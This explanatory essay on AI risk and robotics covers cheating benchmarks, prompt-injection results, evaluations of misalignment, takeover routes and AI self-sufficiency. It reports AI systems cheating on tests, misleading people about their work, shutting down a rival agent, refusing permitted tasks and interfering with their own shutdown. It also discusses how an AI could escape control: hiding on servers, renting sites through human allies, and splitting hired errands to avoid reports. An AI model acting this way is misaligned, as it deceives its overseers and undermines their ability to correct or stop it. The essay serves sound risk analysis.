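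CheatBench gives much higher rates than Gray Swan, though some of the same names appear at the high and low ends of both. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated least, at 11 percent, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39 percent. Gemini and DeepSeek models reached 75 percent and Grok 78 percent. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on the test, told IT Brew that a simple instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes limit cheating. Here too, a model's score depends partly on the instructions its users give it.

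The models rank differently on prompt injection, which Gray Swan also measures. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that two of Google's Gemini 4 models did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3 and 2.5 percent of the time within 15 attempts. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3 percent. Resistance to prompt injection affects how easily someone could hijack a robot, whereas cheating is closer to acting against human control, so a buyer who looked at only one of these scores could choose the wrong robot.

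Even the lowest rates of cheating may be too high for a machine that works all day. According to TechRadar, Gray Swan argues that the goal should be very close to zero, because agents have many chances to cheat each day in ordinary work. Gray Swan also warns that cheating on a low-stakes task points to larger problems when the stakes are higher. Research that Anthropic published in August 2026 supports this concern, according to Faisal, because models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehavior.

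### Scoring the chore and the conduct separately

Robot test scores could easily fail to separate skill from good conduct. A robot that never moves would get full marks on a test that counts only bad acts, because it would never burn the dinner or ignore an order to stop. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic makes a similar point about chatbots. A model that refuses every question about suicide could do well on a test that rewards refusals, yet fail a person who needs help. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

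Combining the two measures in one number hides how often a robot acts dangerously. Suppose two robots each complete 45 out of 100 chores safely. The first finishes 50 chores, 5 of them dangerously, and the second finishes 90, 45 of them dangerously. They have the same score for safe completion, but the first mainly needs more physical skill, while the second is too dangerous to use in a home. The 12 percent figure for chores that robots safely completed in real homes is also a combined score, so on its own it doesn't show how many of the failures were dangerous.

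Even separate scores can mislead if they ignore how often a system had the chance to do something dangerous. A robot might light the stove in 50 of 100 attempts at cooking and forget to turn it off one in ten of those times, leaving it on 5 times. If an update to its hands lets it light the stove in 90 attempts and it still forgets one time in ten, it will leave the stove on 9 times. Its judgment hasn't changed, but a researcher who counted only dangerous outcomes would conclude that skill had made the robot more careless. Dividing the number of dangerous acts by the number of chances to commit one avoids this error.

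The family still faces 9 dangerous evenings instead of 5. That raw count is the right measure of how much danger the robot brings into the house, but changes in its conduct should be measured by the rate per opportunity. The same distinction applies to interruptions. A clumsy robot that gives up on most chores by itself will rarely be in the middle of one when its owner wants it to stop, so it will have few chances to show whether it would stop.

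*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, uses "deeper capability entails broader risk" as an organizing principle. It begins with a face-recognition lock, which an attacker can fool only through its camera. A museum guide robot can also be fooled by misleading language, and a self-driving car by false information about its route. Humanoids add the danger of physical manipulation, and future robots with memory and software tools would have the most weaknesses. The survey is mainly about attackers. Each added ability gives an attacker another way in or something more to misuse, which makes hijacking and misuse worse without giving the robot any motive of its own.

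### When safety depends on weakness

A model can behave better than its predecessor and still be more dangerous. *Claude Mythos*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reports that Anthropic said in 2026 that its Mythos model could be both the best aligned model so far and the one whose failures were the most dangerous. A more capable model gets more important work and less supervision, and it can fail in ways that nobody expected. For instance, a model that misbehaves in 4 percent of 100 supervised tasks causes 4 incidents, while a successor that misbehaves in 1 percent of 10,000 less closely supervised tasks causes 100.

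Anthropic raised its rating for the risk from misaligned models from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. The August assessment covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. In tests designed to bring out bad behavior, Mythos 5 sometimes misled people about the quality of its work, and it shut down a rival agent when several were competing in the same workspace. It also refused or tried to renegotiate some permitted tasks that it judged harmful. These were extreme, controlled situations, but a more obedient model would not have shown some of this behavior, however skilled it was.

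Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues separately about what the company's models can do and what they are inclined to do. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities they could use without people noticing, and that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped detection. If either claim is true, the danger is limited. Anthropic acknowledges that capabilities and inclinations might both change suddenly as models get larger, and that models might recognize tests more often than the company believes.

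METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They describe their review as relatively lightweight because it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

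METR (2025) had made a similar argument a year earlier when it agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, partly because Opus 4 had limited capabilities. Models have since become far more capable, so evaluators can't assume that such a judgment holds for newer ones. By contrast, evidence that a model reliably accepts correction would remain useful if the model became more capable, provided that its inclinations stayed the same.

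Recorded incidents show the same gap between AI agents' inclination to misbehave and their ability to sustain it. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone. In 5 of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. Yet when METR compiled the list, the agents appeared far from able to keep a rogue system running against a determined effort to shut it down.

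A manufacturer that calls its home robot safe because the robot can't work a door handle is making the same kind of argument. The robot may have stayed in the kitchen every time its owner closed the door, but that is no evidence of whether it would stay if it could open the door. After an update that improves the robot's grip, the manufacturer would have to test the robot's behavior again, with the door closed but unlocked.

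## Does an AI need a body to escape human control?

An AI system can act against human control without a body, at least on a small scale. In Palisade Research's tests, some language models interfered with their own shutdown using only software. Even when a model plans a robot's work, confining the robot doesn't necessarily confine the model, because the model may be running on a distant server. If it has an internet connection, it can do a good deal without moving the robot. People disagree about whether an AI system without a body could go on to defeat people determined to stop it.

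Brooks wrote in Robohub in 2014 that a "successfully malevolent" AI would need a direct understanding of the world, an understanding of people deep enough to outwit them, and "dexterous hands and/or other tools that could out manipulate people". The strength of this claim depends on what counts as a tool. If Brooks meant grippers and drills, his claim implies that an AI without a body can't be a serious threat. If a bank account or a hired driver also counts, software alone might meet the requirement for tools.

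Holden Karnofsky argues the opposite in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He sets aside the question of motive and supposes that AI systems with roughly human skill at research and planning are working together to overthrow humanity, and that each can do anything a person could do remotely from a computer. He estimates from computing costs that whoever trained the first such system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year, a number equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilization using only the internet.

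Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares base their argument more on AI systems' intelligence than on their numbers. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, an online supplement to their book on superintelligence, they point out that crime bosses have run their organizations from prison. An AI system could likewise get people to help it by paying, blackmailing or tricking them, or simply by asking.

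### What people would still have to do

These routes all depend on people to some extent.

| Route | What the AI system could do by itself | What it would still need from people |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | Exploit flaws in software, or disguise its activity on its owner's servers | Operators who don't notice and who leave the power on |
| Money | Earn it by trading or by selling work online | Banks and sellers that accept its business, often under a person's name |
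| Persuasion | Talk to many people at once | Supporters who agree to help, whether or not they understand the purpose |
| Hiring | Advertise jobs, choose workers and give instructions | Workers who do the job and don't report it |

The first route needs the least cooperation, because breaking into a computer depends on people's mistakes rather than their consent. But servers are in buildings, and people can switch them off. Karnofsky accepts that this would make a takeover harder, since people could attack the few places where most of the servers are if the AI systems' aims became obvious. The systems would therefore need somewhere safe to operate, which he calls an "AI headquarters". He suggests that human allies could rent the servers and buy the property in their own names, so the authorities might not realize what it was.

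Karnofsky suggests that AI systems could spread across several sites, or gain enough allies and weapons to make governments hesitate. He calls this part of his argument speculative, and it is also the part that depends most on people. Both routes would take time, during which people could still intervene.

There is some evidence that AI can win people over. When OpenAI turned off GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT, many users demanded its return, although Yudkowsky and Soares note that the model had only been flattering them and wasn't trying to build a following. They also mention a language model that unintentionally caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. But going to a parade only takes an evening, while someone who sheltered a rogue AI system could go to prison, so these examples are weak evidence of how many people would do that.

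*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) gives a more serious example. An English judge found in 2023 that a chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason a man entered royal grounds with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. The man was mentally ill and told the chatbot about a plan he already had, so the case is evidence that a chatbot can strengthen an intention, but much weaker evidence that it can create one.

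Krook points out that by hiring people, an agent gains all their physical abilities, including driving, moving objects and smelling whether food has gone bad. An AI agent could divide up a job so that none of the workers know what it is for, and then it wouldn't have to persuade them to support its goal.

The more people a plan involves, the more likely it is that one of them will expose it. Suppose each worker has a 5 percent chance of becoming suspicious and reporting the job, independently of the others. With ten workers, the chance that nobody reports anything is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, about 60 percent. With 50 workers, it falls to 8 percent. But if the errands look so ordinary that each worker has only a 0.5 percent chance of reporting them, the chance that none of the 50 does is about 78 percent. Needing human help is therefore a much greater obstacle to a large, obviously sinister plan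 than to one made up of innocent-looking errands.

### AI agents as employers

In February 2026, a website called RentAHuman began letting AI agents post jobs, choose workers and pay them. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) notes that no legal system recognizes an AI employer as a person. The jobs included counting pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour and playing exhibition badminton for $100, according to Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks*. One agent helping to run a convention paid someone to deliver beer when supplies ran low.

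Semafor reports more than 11,000 job ads, but this figure probably counts openings rather than ads. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all the active public listings on February 20 and found only 303. These listings had 12,049 openings in total, exactly the number of jobs shown on the site's homepage. A single ad for people to follow a social media account could have 500 openings.

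Software posted at least some of the listings. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of the 303 came through channels designed for programs, and that one account posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart. But a person can write a program to post jobs, so the study doesn't show how often an AI agent decided for itself to hire someone. Only 14 jobs required the worker to be in a particular place. Workers had filled fewer than 3 percent of the openings, though the study's totals don't all agree.

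Soon after RentAHuman launched, more than 160,000 people had signed up but only 81 agents were posting jobs, according to the site's own figures, reported in Financial Express' *Beyond the bot*. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter who looked for work there earned nothing. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* now advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but this too is a count of available workers rather than jobs. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, says that researchers would need to repeat Mehta and Deshkumar's study on other platforms and over a longer period before generalizing from it.

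They found that RentAHuman labeled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including all 99 that had used the channels for software. This matters even if few of the employers were AI agents, because workers couldn't tell from the label who or what was employing them. Some ads made it clear that the employer was an agent. Krook quotes one in which an agent asked for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to "my human David" outside a club in Barcelona at exactly 7:30 p.m. That agent was apparently running an errand for its user, not acting against human control.

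People could also intervene at the platform. Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple rules for spotting abusive jobs, such as requests to create accounts in bulk. The rules flagged 52 listings with one false alarm, though a careful poster could evade them by rewording the ad. A plan made up of ordinary errands would be harder to catch. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends filters that check what a series of harmless-looking jobs might accomplish together.

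A shop in San Francisco provides better evidence about whether an AI can manage people for months at a time. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, gave Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude models, $100,000, a corporate credit card and instructions to open a shop and make a profit. Blooloop's *Andon Market* reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and let Luna design the shop, advertise for staff and interview applicants by phone. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, the workers are legally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay.

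Luna repeatedly warned a worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but lost track of the attendance policy it had written. The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* explains that Andon Labs eventually told Luna to look up its policies and consider whether the worker was a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. After four months the shop had lost $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. An employee said, "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation." Luna had approved every request for time off, even when that left nobody to open the shop.

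Another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, bought supplies for a conference held by Fortune magazine. Lichtenberg reports that Vendo refused when a member of the magazine's staff asked it to shut itself down and hand control to a person. This is weak evidence of resistance to human control, because the request came from a customer, and an agent that any customer could shut down wouldn't be much use. Vendo had also rejected a forged letter of official approval for another request. It would have been much more worrying if Vendo had refused an instruction from Andon Labs itself.

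AI agents can get people to do physical work for them. But Andon Labs supplied Luna's money, lease and legal standing, and could withdraw them. The shop doesn't show whether an agent could keep people working after its owner, its bank or the police told them to stop.

### Cats, children and Moravec's paradox

Treating AI's failures at simple physical tasks as evidence of safety requires assuming that a machine that is bad at what a child finds easy must also be bad at what adults find hard. *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence* (Currin, 2024) describes a talk at Columbia University in which LeCun said that existing systems "don’t understand the world as well as a housecat", that language models could pass the bar exam but couldn't do simple practical tasks that a child could, and that a 17-year-old can learn to drive with 20 hours of practice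 while fully self-driving cars still didn't exist. These remarks can seem reassuring, but LeCun was explaining what he thought AI would need to reach human-level intelligence.

Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines, and tasks people find hard are often easy for them. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. The usual explanation is that evolution improved our ancestors' senses and movements over hundreds of millions of years, and they now work so smoothly that we barely notice them. Abstract reasoning is much more recent and takes conscious effort, so we think of it as difficult. Machines don't share this history, so what we find difficult is a poor guide to what will be difficult for them.

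Training data probably widens the gap. People have written down an enormous amount of reasoning, but robot developers have to record many of their demonstrations themselves.

Anthropic's robot dog experiment and the simulated humanoid tests both fit this pattern, because the models were much better at writing software than at handling a ball or laundry. Hacking mostly requires understanding and writing software, and persuasion mostly requires language, so neither depends on being able to handle objects.

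LeCun's argument is stronger as a claim about planning. He said that language models lack a "world model", which predicts the outcome of a series of actions, and that people and animals need one to reason and plan. If robots fail because the AI system directing them can't predict the results of its actions, the same weakness could ruin a plan to take power. But the models in the humanoid tests failed mostly at grasping. They steered through a warehouse perfectly, which would be surprising if they couldn't predict the results of their actions at all.

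A clumsy robot is therefore weak evidence about the planner behind it. Suppose an observer thinks a model is equally likely to be a strong or a weak planner, and that 80 percent of strong planners and 90 percent of weak ones would be clumsy in a robot body. Seeing the robot drop a plate should lower the observer's estimate that the model is a strong planner only from 50 to 47 percent. (The numbers are invented, but the change will be small whenever clumsiness is common among both.)

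An AI's failures to keep track of its work are more reassuring than its clumsiness with physical objects, because a long plan depends on keeping track. Luna lost its attendance policy, and Vendo recorded buying items it hadn't bought. METR's reviewers likewise relied mainly on limited capabilities when they judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low. But a model could become much better at keeping track of a plan without getting better at physical tasks, and people watching it load a dishwasher would have no warning.

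### How much robots add

If an AI system could take over without a body, robots might make little difference. *Do general-purpose robots meaningfully increase ASI takeover risk?*, a question posted on the online forum LessWrong, considers this possibility for artificial superintelligence (ASI). It describes a world where trillions of robots work in homes and factories before anyone builds AI that matches people in general ability. The robots would give a superintelligence a ready supply of physical workers and make it easier to secure data centers. But a superintelligence might have so many other ways to gain power that robots would add only negligible risk. According to the post, Christiano and Bostrom have both argued that AI could take over without robots, but they don't address how much more likely robots would make a takeover.

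Some simple probability helps to explain why people disagree. Suppose an AI system attempts a takeover. Let a be the probability that it succeeds by routes that don't involve robots, and let b be the probability that robots open a route that succeeds. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) = a + b(1 − a)

Robots add b(1 − a), because they make a difference only when everything else would have failed. With b = 0.3, the results are as follows.

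| Chance of success without robots (a) | Chance of success with robots | Added by robots |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

People who expect AI to become overwhelmingly intelligent are in effect assuming a high value of a. Yudkowsky and Soares think it plausible that a superintelligence wouldn't need robots, since a couple of human assistants with access to a laboratory might be enough. In the first row, banning robots would still leave a 90 percent chance of disaster, so people with this view have good reason to worry more about AI's intelligence than about robots. Someone who expects AI to remain more limited, and thinks that people could usually trace its money and shut down its servers, is closer to the last row, where robots account for most of the danger.

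Robots could also affect whether a limited system attempts a takeover at all. If the system compares the likely results of its actions, as the coffee robot does, a rise in its chance of success from 10 to 37 percent could make an attempt worth the risk. But if a takeover were as easy as in the classic arguments that *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* examines, the system would have little reason to wait for robots.

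The comparison changes if b depends on how capable the AI system is, because a limited system might also be bad at using robots. If a = 0.1 and b = 0.05, robots add only 0.045. For a superintelligence with a = 0.9 and b = 0.9, they add 0.09, twice as much. People who expect limited AI therefore have more reason to worry about robots only if they think such AI could use them well.

The two routes are also unlikely to be independent. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI system could take charge of robots by hacking or by manipulating people, the same skills it would use without robots. Robots would add nothing if the only systems able to get them were ones whose hacking would have succeeded anyway. But robots might make a plan succeed that would otherwise fail. For example, an AI system might hide on a company's servers until someone came to unplug them, and then need a robot to block the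 door. Robots could also replace hired workers, who might become suspicious and call the police.

Robots could also make a takeover harder. If they remained under reliable human control, they could guard data centers or help people retake them, which would lower a.

The order of events also matters. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that the longer AI takes to become very intelligent, the more robots there will be for it to take over. A commenter in *Is it ethical to work on general-purpose robots*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, expects advanced AI to automate much physical labor with robots, but only after a takeover. In that case, b would be close to zero at the time of the takeover, and the number of robots today would be a poor measure of the risk.

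These figures are all about gaining power, but an AI system would also have to keep it. A system that gained power by hiring and persuading people would still need people to maintain its hardware. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a LessWrong post, argues that a takeover can't last unless AI can do without those people, and that this will require better robots. If that argument is right, robots matter even if a is 0.9.

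## When would robots free AI from depending on people?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that killing everyone would be suicide for an AI system, because people power and repair the machines it runs on. The argument answers a warning from Yudkowsky that losing a conflict with a powerful AI system could look like everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second. People would have lost in that case, but the AI system wouldn't have won. The argument has three premises:

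1. An AI system needs electricity, repairs and eventually new chips.
2. People supply these things, and machines can't yet supply them alone.
3. A system with long-term goals has to keep running to achieve them.

Such a system would have a strong reason to keep people alive until machines could replace them. This reason is instrumental, like the coffee robot's reason to stay on.

The second premise holds for now. AI Impacts points out that power grids have many parts that can break, and that GPUs, the processors that run most large AI models, last only about five to seven years. Making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Only a few companies, spread around the world, can do each step, and their engineers learn much of the job through apprenticeship and experience.

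Turchin reaches a similar conclusion in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*. To rule a world without people, an AI system would need robotic infrastructure that runs without them. It could destroy humanity and itself without robots, or rule by forcing people to work for it. Many scenarios in which AI rules without people rely on microscopic machines that copy themselves. Turchin thinks ordinary robots could be enough, including humanoids to operate machinery designed for people. But other countries might notice these robots and attack before the system was independent.

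A very intelligent system might work out how to do all these jobs, but AI Impacts argues that it would be risking its future on skills it had never tested, and that people would notice if it tested them. A chip factory is much harder for an AI system to hide than its intentions are.

A commenter objected that the post overlooks obvious ways to make the problem easier. For example, an AI system wouldn't need to master every job at once. It would have to do repairs almost immediately, but it could learn to make chips later. If chips last six years and their ages are evenly spread, half of those now running would still work in three years. The system might also need only a few power plants, since factories and homes would no longer be using electricity.

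### From a failed server to a chip factory

Household skills would help with some of this work. When a server in a data center fails, someone has to find it, unplug it, slide it out, put in a spare and reconnect the cables. These movements are similar to taking a tray out of an oven and plugging in a lamp, though the connectors are smaller and mistakes have worse consequences.

A robot that could do only this would keep the building running until something else broke. According to Fortune (2026), data centers and power grids depend on the constant work of electricians, utility crews, heating and cooling technicians, construction laborers and field service workers, among others. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, once observed that few if any robots had the agility and dexterity to fix overhead power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers.

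Robots would also have to make the spare parts from raw materials. According to Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct the buildings and power sources the chips need.

| Job | Similar household skill | What housework doesn't teach |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a failed server | Sliding out an oven tray, plugging in a lamp | Identifying the right machine without disturbing the others |
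| Repair the cooling system | Unscrewing a panel, changing a filter | Diagnosing faults, handling refrigerant |
| Restore a fallen power line | Climbing a ladder | Working at high voltage in bad weather |
| Make a new chip | Almost none | Running and repairing machines that few people understand |

Better robot hands would help with most of these jobs but would not be enough for any of them. Similarly, AI Impacts points out that most people have the hands to do any manual job but would still need training.

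A robot's average success rate is also a poor guide to whether it could keep a data center running. Suppose 5,000 of a data center's 100,000 servers fail each year, and robots replace 99 percent of the failed ones. It loses 50 servers a year, which hardly matters. But if the robots can't repair the one transformer that supplies the building, every server stops.

### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes a self-sufficient AI population as a milestone for the end of this dependence. Such a population consists of AI systems and the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, and it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would have to maintain what already exists, expand, and find new materials and power sources when the old ones ran out.

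By this definition, self-sufficiency requires both capacity and access, so it depends on what AI can do and on where people have put it to work. A model might be able to run a power plant through robots, but if people still did that work, the grid could fail before the model had built enough robots to replace them.

In January 2026, Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. In her forecasts for the year in Planned Obsolescence, she put the chance at 2.5 percent by the end of 2026. She imagined this happening mainly through a sudden jump in AI's abilities, after which AI systems would work out how to survive with the roughly 10,000 humanoid robots then made each year, or with other existing machines.

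A later post in Planned Obsolescence uses farming to show how far off this still was. Yields would probably fall by well over 90 percent without machines, but they would fall by 100 percent without farmers, because the tractors can't work on their own. Cotra says the same is true of every major sector of the economy.

She uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines can barely keep a sector going without people. At "parity", losing the AI systems would slow a sector down more than losing the people would. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left.

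Cotra expects AI research to pass these points first, over roughly five years. The resulting systems would need far less data to learn new skills, including mining and chipmaking, and the remaining work would mostly be building enough robots and deploying AI in enough places. If she is right, AI could gain physical skills late and quickly, so robots' slow progress at laundry would be a poor guide to when AI could do without people.

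### The debate between Cotra and Lee

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in Asterisk magazine, Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when AI will be self-sufficient. Lee thinks there is less than a 10 percent chance of it within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20 percent chance that it will never happen.

Lee and Cotra disagree first about what is holding humanoid robots back. Lee thinks their bodies are not good enough, especially their hands, which lack the human hand's many touch sensors and precise control. Cotra thinks the main problem is the AI that controls them. Physical Intelligence's robots learned to do delicate household tasks using only cameras, which is some evidence for her view. But Lee also says robots use too much energy and break too often, and better software may help less with those problems. He describes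 a prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades.

Suppose an AI population needs ten million working robots and has to replace each one when it wears out. The longer the robots last, the fewer replacements the population needs each year.

| Working life of a robot | New robots needed each year |
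|---|---|
| One week | 520 million |
| One year | 10 million |
| Ten years | 1 million |

Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Repairing robots instead of replacing them would reduce the numbers in the table, but other robots would then have to do the repairs.

Lee also expects people to remain necessary for the last few percent of many jobs. A robot bolted to a factory floor is cheaper and more durable than a humanoid, so companies will often prefer to automate 95 to 99 percent of a task and pay someone to bring the parts or fix the machine. These leftover jobs are spread around the world because, for example, if a resource comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine.

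Cotra asked whether a thousand unskilled people might be enough to fill these gaps if they wore cameras and earpieces so that AI could direct them. Lee agreed that AI could run a society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything, but he thought it would take far more people, perhaps tens of millions. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain AI today.

Lee and Cotra also disagree about how hard it would be to replace workers' knowledge. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things like which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Cotra answers that companies could train AI on this knowledge before it was lost, or that AI systems might become so good at learning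 that they could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

The first answer depends on whether automating the work would be profitable. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, suggested that chip factories have a strong incentive to automate because the United States lacks trained workers. Cotra added that AI companies want more chips than the manufacturer TSMC can make. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable but doubted that replacing the workers would help much, because he assumed most routine tasks there were already automated. The remaining work may require the expertise that is hardest to transfer to either American workers or robots.

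The profit incentive to automate is weaker further up the supply chain, where a component may be essential to AI but too minor to justify its own automation project. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the jobs of making these components together, just as language models learned to write essays, answer questions and program at around the same time.

AI might also become self-sufficient without humanoids. Cotra thinks superintelligent systems could direct people and robots in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent system would probably find some way, but thinks it could take decades. In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, he doubts that intelligence alone would be enough, because living things are so complex that even the best predictions need real experiments, which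 are slow and often go wrong.

Lee and Cotra largely agree on what to watch over the next few years. Lee would follow the number of humanoid robots, their abilities, their cost and how easy they are to repair. A rapid rise in the number of humanoids would change his mind even if their hands stayed poor, because people could redesign other machines with bigger knobs that such hands could turn. Cotra would track the quality of robot hands, the rate of production and progress in general-purpose robotics. She would also map everything that goes into producing AI, to see how many people the process still needs.

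That last measure would be the most useful because it includes specialized machines as well as humanoids. It would also distinguish robots that help people from robots that replace them. If a power company bought 10,000 robots and its repair crews became twice as productive, the company might still be no closer to doing without the crews.

### Robots that build robots

AI could become self-sufficient much sooner if robots speed up their own production. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Forethought researchers Davidson and MacAskill call this an "industrial explosion". They describe three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then robots and factories reproduce without human labor, and finally machines build things atom by atom. They discuss the case for an industrial economy that eventually doubles every week, and how natural resources could limit that growth.

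Growth of this kind depends on how many robots a robot can help to make before it wears out. If each robot's share of the work produces b new robots a year, including the mining, parts and factory construction, and a robot lasts L years on average, the number of robots grows at a yearly rate of about

b − 1/L

and doubles every ln 2 / (b − 1/L) years, as long as b is greater than 1/L. With b = 1 and a working life of ten years, the number doubles about every nine months. With the same b and a life of one year, it doesn't grow at all, because robots wear out as fast as they make new ones. Lee's worry about reliability is therefore also an objection to the industrial explosion. Doubling every week would require a b of at least 36.

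The main objection is that physical production takes time to speed up. Denain and Rivière, writing for Epoch AI, imagine that robots suddenly become so useful at the end of 2027 that demand is practically unlimited. Even in China, a new factory would take at least six to nine months to build. Another bottleneck is the reducer, a precise set of gears that lets a small motor move a heavy limb. Even if robot makers could buy every reducer now produced, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year. They conclude that yearly production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids by the end of 2030 seems clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million is plausible, and more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

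These limits are strong evidence against a sudden explosion in the next few years, but much weaker evidence against a later one. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human managers and workers run the factories, and they mostly set aside robots building robots. They expect that robots building robots would shorten their timelines once the first few waves of production had put enough capable robots to work.

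Governments and companies might start an industrial explosion openly, by building robot factories to make money or keep up with their rivals. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian countries would have an advantage in such a race, and whether the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. An AI system that later turned against people could then take over an economy they had already automated, without having to build a robot army in secret. In the comments on Understanding AI, Lee argued that a rogue AI system couldn't build one unnoticed, because it would need permits, workers and large deliveries even on a remote island.

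### Why dependence might not protect people

An AI system that couldn't survive without people might still take control from them, keeping them alive and making them work. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while people still did essential physical jobs. AI Impacts replies that the system would need the cooperation of every group it depended on, in many countries, which would be much harder to get than the help of a few people it had chosen.

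This reply weakens as robots improve. If the system needs tens of millions of workers, they can threaten to stop working, and it would be very hard to watch or coerce them all. If it needs only a thousand, it could pay them extremely well or have robots guard them. Cotra is particularly concerned about this stage, when a few coerced people or willing helpers could be enough. Partial automation could therefore make a takeover easier to sustain long before AI was self-sufficient.

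The workers could carry out their threat to stop the AI system by shutting down the power grid, but their own hospitals and water pumps use the same grid. To avoid harming themselves, they would need a way to cut off the data centers while keeping essential services running.

An AI system that depended on people might still exterminate them if it thought they were about to shut it down. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that it estimates a 30 percent chance of surviving on robots alone. Exterminating people would lower its estimated odds if it expected a 90 percent chance of surviving with them around, but would raise them if people had discovered its plans and that chance had fallen to 10 percent. A system that overestimated its robots might act too early and destroy itself as well as humanity.

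AI Impacts also recognizes that the argument doesn't apply to a system without long-term goals, since such a system might have no reason to ensure its own survival. It would also have less reason to seek power over people, but it could still harm them while pursuing a short-term goal.

### Losing influence without a rebellion

People could also lose control even if every machine did what its owner asked. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and most customers have money because they work. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given them reasons to provide schools and extend political rights. If machines replaced people in these roles, companies and governments would have less reason to serve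 people.

Competition would push companies to rely less on human workers and close human supervision, since a company that insisted on either might lose to one that didn't. Voters could then find it harder to reverse the shift, because companies that profited from automation could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. A government that got most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits would also have less need to keep its citizens satisfied.

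Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than today but have less and less say in what the economy does. In the absolute case, they struggle to get food, land or energy because AI systems outbid them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that disempowerment becomes permanent when people have lost both meaningful influence and any realistic way to get it back. By that standard, handing over decisions is not enough in itself, because people delegate all the time.

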